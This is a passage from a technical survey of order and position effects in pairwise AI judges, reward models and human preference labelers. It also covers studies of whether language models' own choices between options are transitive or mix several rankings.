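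In one version, the judge saw each pair once, with the earlier-sampled image first, and picked the first image 62.5 percent of the time. On average, the first of the eight images therefore received a reward of 0.625 and the last received 0.376. Sampling order is unrelated to what the images show, so this bonus added noise to the generator's rewards without favoring any particular kind of image.

The table shows the share of prompts for which the trained generator's image scored higher than the original generator's on HPSv2.1, a separate learned measure of human preference.

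| How the judge assessed the eight images | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 56.2 |
| All together, in one order | 55.0 |
| All together, averaged over eight orders | 62.1 |
| In pairs, one order | 62.6 |
| In pairs, both orders, counting votes | 63.2 |
| In pairs, both orders, adding log odds | 66.4 |

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and counting votes gained only 0.6 points over asking once, well within the variation between training runs. Summing the judge's log odds from the two orders beat asking once by 3.4 points, with 24 runs of each method and a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 6.4. People preferred the images from this method to those from single-order training in 54.6 percent of judgments.

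These figures do not isolate the harm caused by the order effect. Counting votes discards information by turning every pair with conflicting verdicts into a tie. Adding log odds also records how strongly the judge prefers an image. The experiment did not include a run that used log odds from a single order, which would have separated the effect of using both orders from the effect of recording preference strength. The order effect did not prevent learning, since training on single-order pairs still beat the original generator on most prompts.

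### Content and order in a pairwise judge

Let $s(A,B)$ be a pairwise judge's score when A comes first, with a positive score meaning that it picks the first answer. Two queries are enough to split the score into a part that depends on the answers and a part that depends on their order:

$$\text{content} = \tfrac12\big[s(A,B) - s(B,A)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac12\big[s(A,B) + s(B,A)\big].$$

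If $s(A,B) = 3$ and $s(B,A) = 1$, the judge picks the first answer both times. The content part is 1 in favor of A, and the order part is 2 in favor of the first position. The verdict changes with the order whenever the order part is larger in magnitude than the content part. A judge with a constant order part will therefore give inconsistent verdicts mostly on close pairs, where the content part is small.

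*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) measured the effects of order and content in a small evaluator that compares two replies using a language model's internal activity. The evaluator was trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between replies. The order effect was on average 1.5 times as large as the content effect. The evaluator picked the reply that people preferred 94.9 percent of the time when it came first, but only 19.2 percent of the time when it came second. In 75.8 percent of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders. Averaging its outputs across the two orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 percent.

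The evaluator's bias toward the first reply did not come from its labels. Kirin randomized the order of the two replies during training, so the preferred reply was equally likely to come first or second. Only the original test used a fixed order, with the preferred reply always first, which made the evaluator look far more accurate than it was. The case therefore shows that a pairwise model can develop an order effect even when its training labels favor neither position.

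Further training removed the effect. The average order part was 0.53 after one pass through the data, 1.26 after two, 0.83 after three and close to zero after four and five. Meanwhile, accuracy averaged over both orders rose only from 63.7 to 65.3 percent. These figures come from a single training run of a small model, so they do not show how often the effect appears or how long it usually lasts.

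An earlier check had missed the problem. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after the swap. This seemed reassuring, but the check could not detect a general preference for the first position, because adding the same constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

### Pairwise reward models after a swap

Larger pairwise reward models also change which answer they prefer when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on six benchmarks with the answers in fixed, reversed and random order. RRM-7B and two versions of RM-R1-7B write out their reasoning before choosing. Rubric-RM and the researchers' own Rubric-ARM first write a list of criteria for the prompt.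 The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the gap between the best and worst orders, averaged across all six benchmarks.

| Reward model | Fixed order | Reverse order | Random order | Average gap, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 | 75.8 | 51.0 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
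| Rubric-RM | 70.8 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.3 |

RRM-7B scored 75.8 percent, but its accuracy was only about chance when the order was random. The RM-R1 models' scores changed most with order on a different benchmark, InfoBench, where the Qwen version scored 81.8 percent in one order and 69.9 percent in the other.

Swings like these can understate an order effect. If the correct answers are split evenly between the two positions, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50 percent in either order and shows no swing. RRM-7B's 46-point swing is possible only if at least 73 percent of the correct answers were in the same position.

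Xu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability partly to shuffling the answers during training. Their comparison does not establish this, because the five models also differ in their data and training methods. A direct test would be to train two copies of a judge on the same labels, with the answers shuffled for one copy and in a fixed order for the other.

The effect also appears in larger models and in models that were not trained as judges. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asks models to pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0 percent of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7 percent when it came second. The specialized prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was right 94.9 percent of the time in the first case and 9.8 percent in the second. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a video reward model, reversed its preference when the order was swapped on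 29.9 percent of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4 percent in another.

### Order effects in AI labels and Writing-Zero

AI judges that supply training labels also have order effects. Lee and colleagues found that the largest of three PaLM 2 models chose the same position after the two responses were swapped in 18 percent of pairs, the middle one in 21 percent and the smallest in 56 percent. The four newer judges that Zarei and colleagues tested did so in 24 to 53 percent of pairs when they had to name a winner. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports more severe bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and much less bias when models reason at length before answering.

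Position preference also varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5, a moderate one in GPT-4o-mini and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The order effect in a student model's training labels could therefore depend on which judge produced them.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined order effects in both a teacher model and the judge trained on its output, which compared pairs of creative texts, mostly in Chinese. The researchers took 1,000 pairs with known preferences, put each pair in both orders and had the teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write critiques and scores. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60 percent of the time. The researchers then kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples counting both orders.

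The filter had removed Claude's preference for the first text from the recorded verdicts, but their judge, based on Qwen3-32B, favored the second text after learning from these examples. As with Kirin's evaluator, the labels do not explain the order effect in the trained model.

The researchers next trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for scoring the preferred text higher. The preferred text came first in half the pairs. The share of verdicts for the first text moved toward 50 percent, because a judge that favors one position loses reward whenever the preferred text is in the other.

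That share still varied widely from batch to batch, so the researchers added a weight that gives more credit to correct verdicts for the position the judge currently picks less often. If the judge picks the second text in 60 of 100 comparisons, correct verdicts for the first text count 1.2 times as much as usual and correct verdicts for the second count 0.8 times as much. This visibly reduced the variation. However, even with an overall share of 50 percent, individual verdicts could still change when the two texts are swapped, since a judge could favor the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

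Other studies found that training tends to weaken order effects but doesn't always remove them. REPAIR's judge became more consistent across orders even when it was trained on labels with added errors. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), two judges became steadily more consistent with more training data, and the one with the weaker starting model improved substantially. But the fine-tuned judge in *JudgeLM* (2023) still preferred the first answer.

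### Remedies and what they leave behind

Randomizing the order of answers is the easiest remedy. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) did this when collecting 20,000 comparisons of spoken answers, which listeners must hear one at a time. Randomizing breaks the link between position and content across the dataset, but each label still reflects any advantage the winner got from its position. A score-based model has to average out this noise over many pairs.

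Asking an AI judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of queries, and it removes the effect of order only if researchers combine the scores or log odds. Combining only the verdicts produces a tie whenever they conflict, as Qwen3-VL-8B's did on 45 percent of the closely matched pairs that Chang and colleagues used to study their judges. Neither method corrects the judge's biases about content, such as a preference for longer answers.

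Some developers discard every pair whose verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. Xu and colleagues do this when they use Rubric-ARM to label DPO data, though for reinforcement learning they average the verdicts from the two orders. The filter removes mostly pairs whose responses are close in quality, so the policy learns mainly from pairs with a clear difference.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the judge. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had AI judges choose among three or four images for each of 300 prompts and compared their choices with human ratings from 0 to 1. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image in 49 percent of calls, compared with 28 percent expected by chance. It chose the same image in all three orders tested on only 121 prompts. Its choices on those prompts beat random selection by 0.141 points, while its choices on the rest were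 0.030 points worse than random, so keeping only the consistent prompts removed choices that were, on average, worse than random. A judge with 8 billion parameters had almost no position bias, and the same filter mostly discarded good choices.

Voting across the three orders raised the smaller judge's advantage over random selection from 0.039 to 0.065 without discarding any prompts. Requiring agreement with a second, weaker judge made the results worse. On the 59 prompts where the two judges agreed, their choices were 0.060 points worse than random. Both judges favored early positions, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to the images.

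Developers can also train the judge to be consistent. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both orders. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses self-training that takes the judge's consistency into account, and reports gains of 1.4 to 5.3 points in agreement across orders. But a judge that always picks the longer answer would earn the full consistency reward even when that answer is worse, so this training also needs a separate check on whether the verdicts are right.

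A pairwise model can also be symmetric by design. Kirin trained a small network that scores every pair in both orders and subtracts one score from the other, so the order of the replies never affects its preference. It picked the preferred reply 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for a similar network that scores each reply separately. Such a network can still learn a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because symmetry only ensures that its preference within each pair stays the same when the replies are swapped.

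Scoring one answer at a time means neither answer comes first, but it is less precise. Qwen3-VL-8B's ratings from 1 to 10 were too coarse to separate similar images, and the generator trained on those ratings did worse than any trained on pairs. Other order effects can also remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that grade with a rubric, a list of criteria or score levels, and finds that a cosmetic choice of ordering changes the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

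### Order effects in human labels

Researchers have measured order effects far less often in people than in AI judges, and few human preference datasets allow a clean estimate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report one of the few large counts from human annotators. Several annotators compared each pair of answers. The second answer won 41.6 percent of the comparisons, the first won 36.5 percent, and the rest had no clear winner.

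Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the five-point difference. The annotators may have given more weight to the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. When the annotators rated each answer's helpfulness separately, the second answer scored higher 39.3 percent of the time and the first 33.9 percent. This is consistent with a real difference in quality, but the annotators saw both answers while rating them, so an order effect could have shifted the ratings too. If stronger models did write more of the second answers, then position correlated with content in this dataset, and a score-based reward model would learn any human order effect as bias.

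A swap test on people would distinguish between the explanations. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed a human study of 750 pairs to mirror the swap test they gave AI judges. The results of such a test need to be compared with chance, because someone choosing at random picks the answer shown first in both orders a quarter of the time and the answer shown second in both orders another quarter.

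People also change their preferred answer when the order stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. If a swap test found that people changed their preferred answer on a third of pairs, ordinary instability could account for nearly all of those changes. Someone who changes their answer after a swap has chosen the same position twice. Random changes should produce two first-position choices as often as two second-position choices, so there would be evidence of an order effect if one were more common than the other.

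### Rater state bias as a hypothesis

A label might also depend on when in a long stretch of work the labeler gives it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labelers strained by sustained exposure to distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data from labelers.

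Their model follows the same route as the order bonus. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from labelers in a changed state, and that state shifts a preference rate by $\delta$, the overall rate becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the rate without the shift. With illustrative values of 20 percent for $f$ and 15 points for $\delta$, an even split becomes 53 percent. The fitted score gap is 0.12, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favored answer by about 3.3. Randomizing the order of the two answers would not help, because the shift favors a kind of content and not a position.

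More labels would not remove the shift either, even if every labeler worked independently. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. None of these values comes from measurements of preference labelers, and the evidence of psychological strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling.

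If the hypothesis is correct, labelers should increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content, and trained models should show the validating style mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness, not on neutral questions. Testing the first prediction requires records of individual labelers, which companies keep private. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and labeling instructions.

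For the second prediction, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B, including those before and after DPO. The pilot can show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and whether that style changes during preference training. It cannot link a change to the state of human labelers, because GPT-4o rated the newly generated DPO comparisons.

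## Whether trained models' own choices are intransitive, and what causes it

Some researchers ask a trained model to choose between many pairs of options and check whether a single ranking could account for its choices. The options are mostly events, moral violations or investments rather than answers to a prompt. The choices therefore show how a model compares options, and standard DPO data do not train such comparisons directly.

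### One utility for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger models' choices fit a single set of scores better than smaller models' choices did. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, showed each pair in both orders, and counted the answers to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

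To turn these rates into scores, they used a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. In every comparison, the utility of each outcome varies around its average along a bell curve, and the higher value wins. The chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

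Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all, so the researchers fitted utilities to a first batch and then favored pairs whose fitted utilities were close or whose outcomes had few comparisons so far.

The fitted utilities predicted test choices more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cycles were also rarer in these models, making up less than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

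A low cycle rate is easier to achieve with these outcomes than with several answers to one prompt. Few triples drawn from outcomes about kayaks, poverty and asteroids will be closely matched, and GPT-4-Turbo's violations roughly doubled when it compared closely matched models. Combining the results from both presentation orders also turns a choice that depends on position into a near-tie. The accuracy test checks only whether the fitted utilities predict the right winner, not whether they predict how often it wins.

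### Strong stochastic transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and rejected the single ranking. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each set, in both orders and four wordings, several times.

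The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, the rule behind Chen and colleagues' strongly transitive preferences. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then

$$P(A \succ C) \;\geq\; \max\big[P(A \succ B),\; P(B \succ C)\big].$$

This follows if each item has a single score and the noise is the same for every item. If A scores far above B, and B scores no lower than C, then A scores at least as far above C as above B.

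Choices can break this rule without forming a cycle. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C 60 percent of the time and the ranking C, A, B 40 percent of the time. It always picks A over B, but it picks B over C and A over C only 60 percent of the time. The rule requires it to pick A over C every time, so it falls short by 40 percentage points.

Chawla and colleagues averaged such shortfalls over all triples of items, counting a triple that obeys the rule as zero. To estimate how much shortfall would appear by chance in a finite sample, they fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between two items' overall shares of wins, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly all combinations of model and task. Some violations were full cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male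 athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

This result is compatible with the model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 3 for A and 0.5 for the other two. A then beats B 63 percent of the time, B beats C 92 percent and A beats C 74 percent. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, but they come from one set of average utilities, and the majority preferences form no cycle. Chawla and colleagues rule out only noise that is the same for every item. They do so only approximately, because differences in shares of wins track differences in scores closely only when the scores are not too spread out.

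They also repeated the test separately for each wording and order, to check that neither had caused the violations. The split by order cannot rule out order as the cause, because each half always puts the lower-numbered item first or always puts it second, and a constant preference for the first position can then create a cycle. Suppose C, B and A have scores of 1.2, 0.5 and 0, coming first adds 1 to an item's log odds, and the prompts always show each pair in alphabetical order. A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.3, and C beats A by 0.2. Pooling both orders would cancel this effect and restore the ranking C, B, A. The rejections on the pooled data are therefore the stronger evidence, although those data also mix four wordings that could each produce a different ranking.

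### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent rankings, much as a group of consistent voters can produce a Condorcet cycle. Their mixture model first draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then either picks at random or follows the Bradley–Terry model for that ranking:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(\theta_{A,k}-\theta_{B,k}\big)\right].$$

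Here $\theta_{A,k}$ is A's score in ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of random picks. The model can use up to five rankings. The researchers summarize the weights $\pi_k$ as an effective number of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2, while two with weights of 90 and 10 percent count as about 1.4.

The first number in each table cell is the average shortfall beyond what chance would produce, in percentage points. It is the median over the eight combinations of wording and order, so it may include some of the order effect just described. The second number is the effective number of rankings in the pooled data.

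| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 / 4.9 | 2.4 / 1.6 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 3.1 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 3.5 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 1.0 |
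| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 / 2.8 | 3.8 / 1.9 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 / 2.9 | 1.7 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.1 | – / 3.0 |

The smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, has the largest violations on three of the four tasks, and its violations on half-lives are far larger than those of any other model with a reported figure. However, larger models are not always more consistent. The largest, Qwen 3.6 35B, ranks cities almost perfectly but does about as badly as Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas.

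In eight cells the mixture model found only one ranking, yet the choices still broke strong stochastic transitivity. OLMo's choices about half-lives are the clearest case, with an average excess of 7.7 points. Something other than a mixture must explain those violations, possibly order effects, uneven noise or errors tied to particular pairs. The ranking counts near five are also uncertain. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. Four of the table's 28 fits also did not converge properly.

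Predictions for withheld pairs give better support to the mixture. The researchers withheld every comparison of a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until each pair had been withheld once. In most cases, the mixture predicted the rates for the withheld pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

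One source of pair-specific error remains. Chawla and colleagues describe a procedure that gives each pair two random letters as labels and keeps them for all of that pair's queries. If a model favors one letter, the rate for that pair would shift, and more queries would not average the shift away. They mention a test with fixed letters but did not run it.

### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh moral violations on a consistent scale. The researchers took seven principles from moral psychology: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model read two one-sentence violations of different principles and chose the worse one. The researchers used six groups of violations, from most to least severe, and showed every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets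 of 21 choices for each of five models, or 60 sets in all.

They read each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output, so the rates contain no sampling error. All the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Model | One ranking fits | One ranking fits decisively | A mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
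| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

A single ranking fits if, on each of the 21 pairs, the model favors the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, and it fits decisively if the model does so at least 90 percent of the time. If a model chose at random, only about one set of 21 verdicts in 400 would form a ranking, so 36 in 60 is far more than chance would produce.

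The 24 failures may also involve few cycles. Each set of seven principles contains 35 triples, and one cyclic triple makes a set fail, so the failures require at least 24 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or 1.1 percent. That minimum is close to the rate in *Utility Engineering*, which is under 1 percent of triples, although a 40 percent failure rate for sets sounds much worse.

Only 13 of the 60 sets met all the conditions for a mixture of rankings, which is hard to reconcile with Chawla and colleagues' explanation. In a mixture, the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A cannot add up to more than 2, a condition that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people. With seven options, further conditions apply. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, but is evenly split between A and C, passes the test for a single ranking but fails the test for a mixture, because the three rates add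 up to 2.5.

Pooling may reconcile the two studies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did on its own. If a model follows different rankings in different contexts, combining the contexts will produce a mixture. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model has no term for wording or order, so some of the rankings estimated with it could be specific to particular prompts.

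Averaging also produced a hierarchy that did not describe individual choices. For the four models that passed, the averages ranked physical harm to people as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from its separate sets. Llama 4 still failed after averaging. Of its 35 triples, 11 were intransitive, more than the 8.75 that coin flips would produce on average.

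Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. In 8 of the 30, the swap changed whether the model's choices fit any ranking at all.

### Choices between investments

Models' choices are closer to perfectly transitive when the options differ in only two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They tested 180 triples of portfolios, showed each pair in both orders and subtracted the effect of position before looking for cycles.

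Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no cycles. Seven others were consistent on 95.7 to 99.4 percent of the scored triples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent on 85.7 percent. These rates slightly understate the models' consistency because Buchanan and Foster scored a triple only if the first two choices implied what the third should be. This rule excludes many consistent triples but no cyclic ones.

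The rates also depended on the prompt's wording, even when the portfolios were the same. A more compact prompt lowered Ministral 3 8B's consistency from 99.4 to 89.3 percent, and one with more neutral verbs lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 98.6 to 89.0 percent.

The models' choices were transitive but still depended on the position of the options. When both options were the same portfolio, most models put nearly all the probability on one position. Among the seven open-weight models, position never decided the choice if one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It decided 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of choices between portfolios designed to be equally attractive. Asking four of the models to reason first increased the position effect in each.

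The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third portfolio, worse than the other two in both return and risk, and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single comparison, 0.12 would mean the odds had changed about fifteenfold. The strength of a model's preferences can thus change even when its ranking of the options is stable.

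### Dollar amounts

The instability in strength shows up directly when models state prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wants in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They asked 300 questions, 15 times each. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent.

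Answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to \$500 for flight X and \$420 for flight Y, and the airline charges \$400 for X and \$360 for Y. X is worth \$100 more than its price, and Y is worth \$60 more. Y would therefore have to be \$40 cheaper to match X. If the model answers "\$100 cheaper" when asked directly, no set of dollar values fits all its answers.

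For each of nine combinations of domain and description, Ford and colleagues fitted the best possible dollar values to the average answers and measured the remaining error. The error was too large to be chance in all nine for five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and in four for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different structure.

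The answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly for 42 to 88 percent of the 48 pairs tested, depending on the model, but clearly favored opposite items in only 1 to 6 pairs. The researchers also compared each direct answer with the sum of the answers along a chain of smaller steps, much as Xing adds log odds around a loop. The sum differed significantly from the direct answer in 6 to 69 percent of comparisons, but again the two rarely favored opposite items.

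These inconsistencies are in the amounts the models gave, and they can occur without any cycle in the models' choices. The models were also estimating a described person's preferences, and people's own statements about what they would pay vary with the question. Without human answers to the same questions, the study cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

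### Pretraining text or preference labels

Chawla and colleagues suggest two sources for the rankings inside a model. Developers first train it on text by millions of people with incompatible values, then on pooled feedback from annotators who may judge the same comparison by different standards. The study does not separate the effects of these two sources, and all seven models it tested had already gone through instruction or reasoning training.

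The factual tasks are evidence that preference labels are not the only source of inconsistency. Isotope half-lives and city populations are measurable facts, so disagreement over values cannot explain contradictions about them. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, produced contradictory rankings of Denver, the 19th largest US city. Its dominant ranking put Denver 41st of 50, while two others, with a combined weight of 41 percent, put it third. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for the whole dataset.

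Partial knowledge is a simpler explanation for errors of this kind. A model may associate Denver with large cities in one context and with mid-sized ones in another. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no violations on city populations, which would be expected if it knows the figures. Preference training could still reduce or increase such confusion, but the confusion can arise without disagreement among labelers.

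DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B allow a rough comparison of later training because both started from the same pretrained Qwen model. DeepSeek trained one to imitate its larger R1 model, and Alibaba trained the other as a chat assistant. The DeepSeek version had twice the excess violations on moral dilemmas (7.8 points against 3.9) but fewer on the other three tasks, including half-lives (2.1 against 5.5). Later training therefore appears to make a model more intransitive on some tasks and less on others. The two versions differ in too many ways to attribute this to preference labels. For example, only the DeepSeek version reasons before it answers.

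Mazeika and colleagues point to pretraining for a different reason. They found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across developers, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this convergence. But developers also collect similar kinds of feedback, so similar preference training could produce the same pattern. The evidence also concerns what the models prefer, not why their choices sometimes form cycles.

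The Moral Machine results hint that training on pooled labels may move a model toward the majority's view. Human votes on the same dilemmas split into several rankings. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26 percent, favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking, which resembles the first. That fits the experiment in which DPO on opposing labels moved a policy toward the majority's opinions. But Gemma 3 12B, from the same developer, matches neither of these rankings. Gemma 4 also has about three rankings of jokes, so its training did not reduce every kind of judgment to one view.

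### Before and after preference training

None of these five studies compares the same model before and after preference training, which would isolate the effect of the preference labels. The two untrained students in ELSPR were chat models that had already gone through preference training, so they cannot serve as the "before" model.

Buchanan and Foster tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after training it to match the odds implied by a chosen formula for trading return against risk, rather than on preference labels. Before this training, the model was consistent on 99.4 percent of scored triples. A version trained to be almost indifferent to risk reached 100 percent, while a more risk-averse version fell to 95.8 percent, with cycles in 5 of 120 triples. The training targets for both versions contained no cycles, and the training penalized cyclic choices. A few cycles in a trained model therefore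 don't prove that its training data contained any.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues also simulated a citizens' assembly with a language model and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on test questions. This shows that training on verdicts can change a model's verdicts, as it did for the pairwise judges. DPO on written answers may have a much weaker effect on how a model compares options. The paper also does not report cycles before and after training.

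Researchers could make the missing comparison using open models with published checkpoints, such as Tulu 3. They could give the checkpoints from before and after DPO the same triples, present each pair in both orders and several wordings, and count cycles after averaging the two orders. Reading the probabilities of the two labels would let them include the pretrained model, which may not follow an instruction to answer with one letter. They would need to check how much probability falls on other words, since even the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of it outside the two options. A rise in cycles after DPO would not show whether contradictory labels caused it. To test that, they would have to train a second copy from the same starting checkpoint on the same number of consistent labels.
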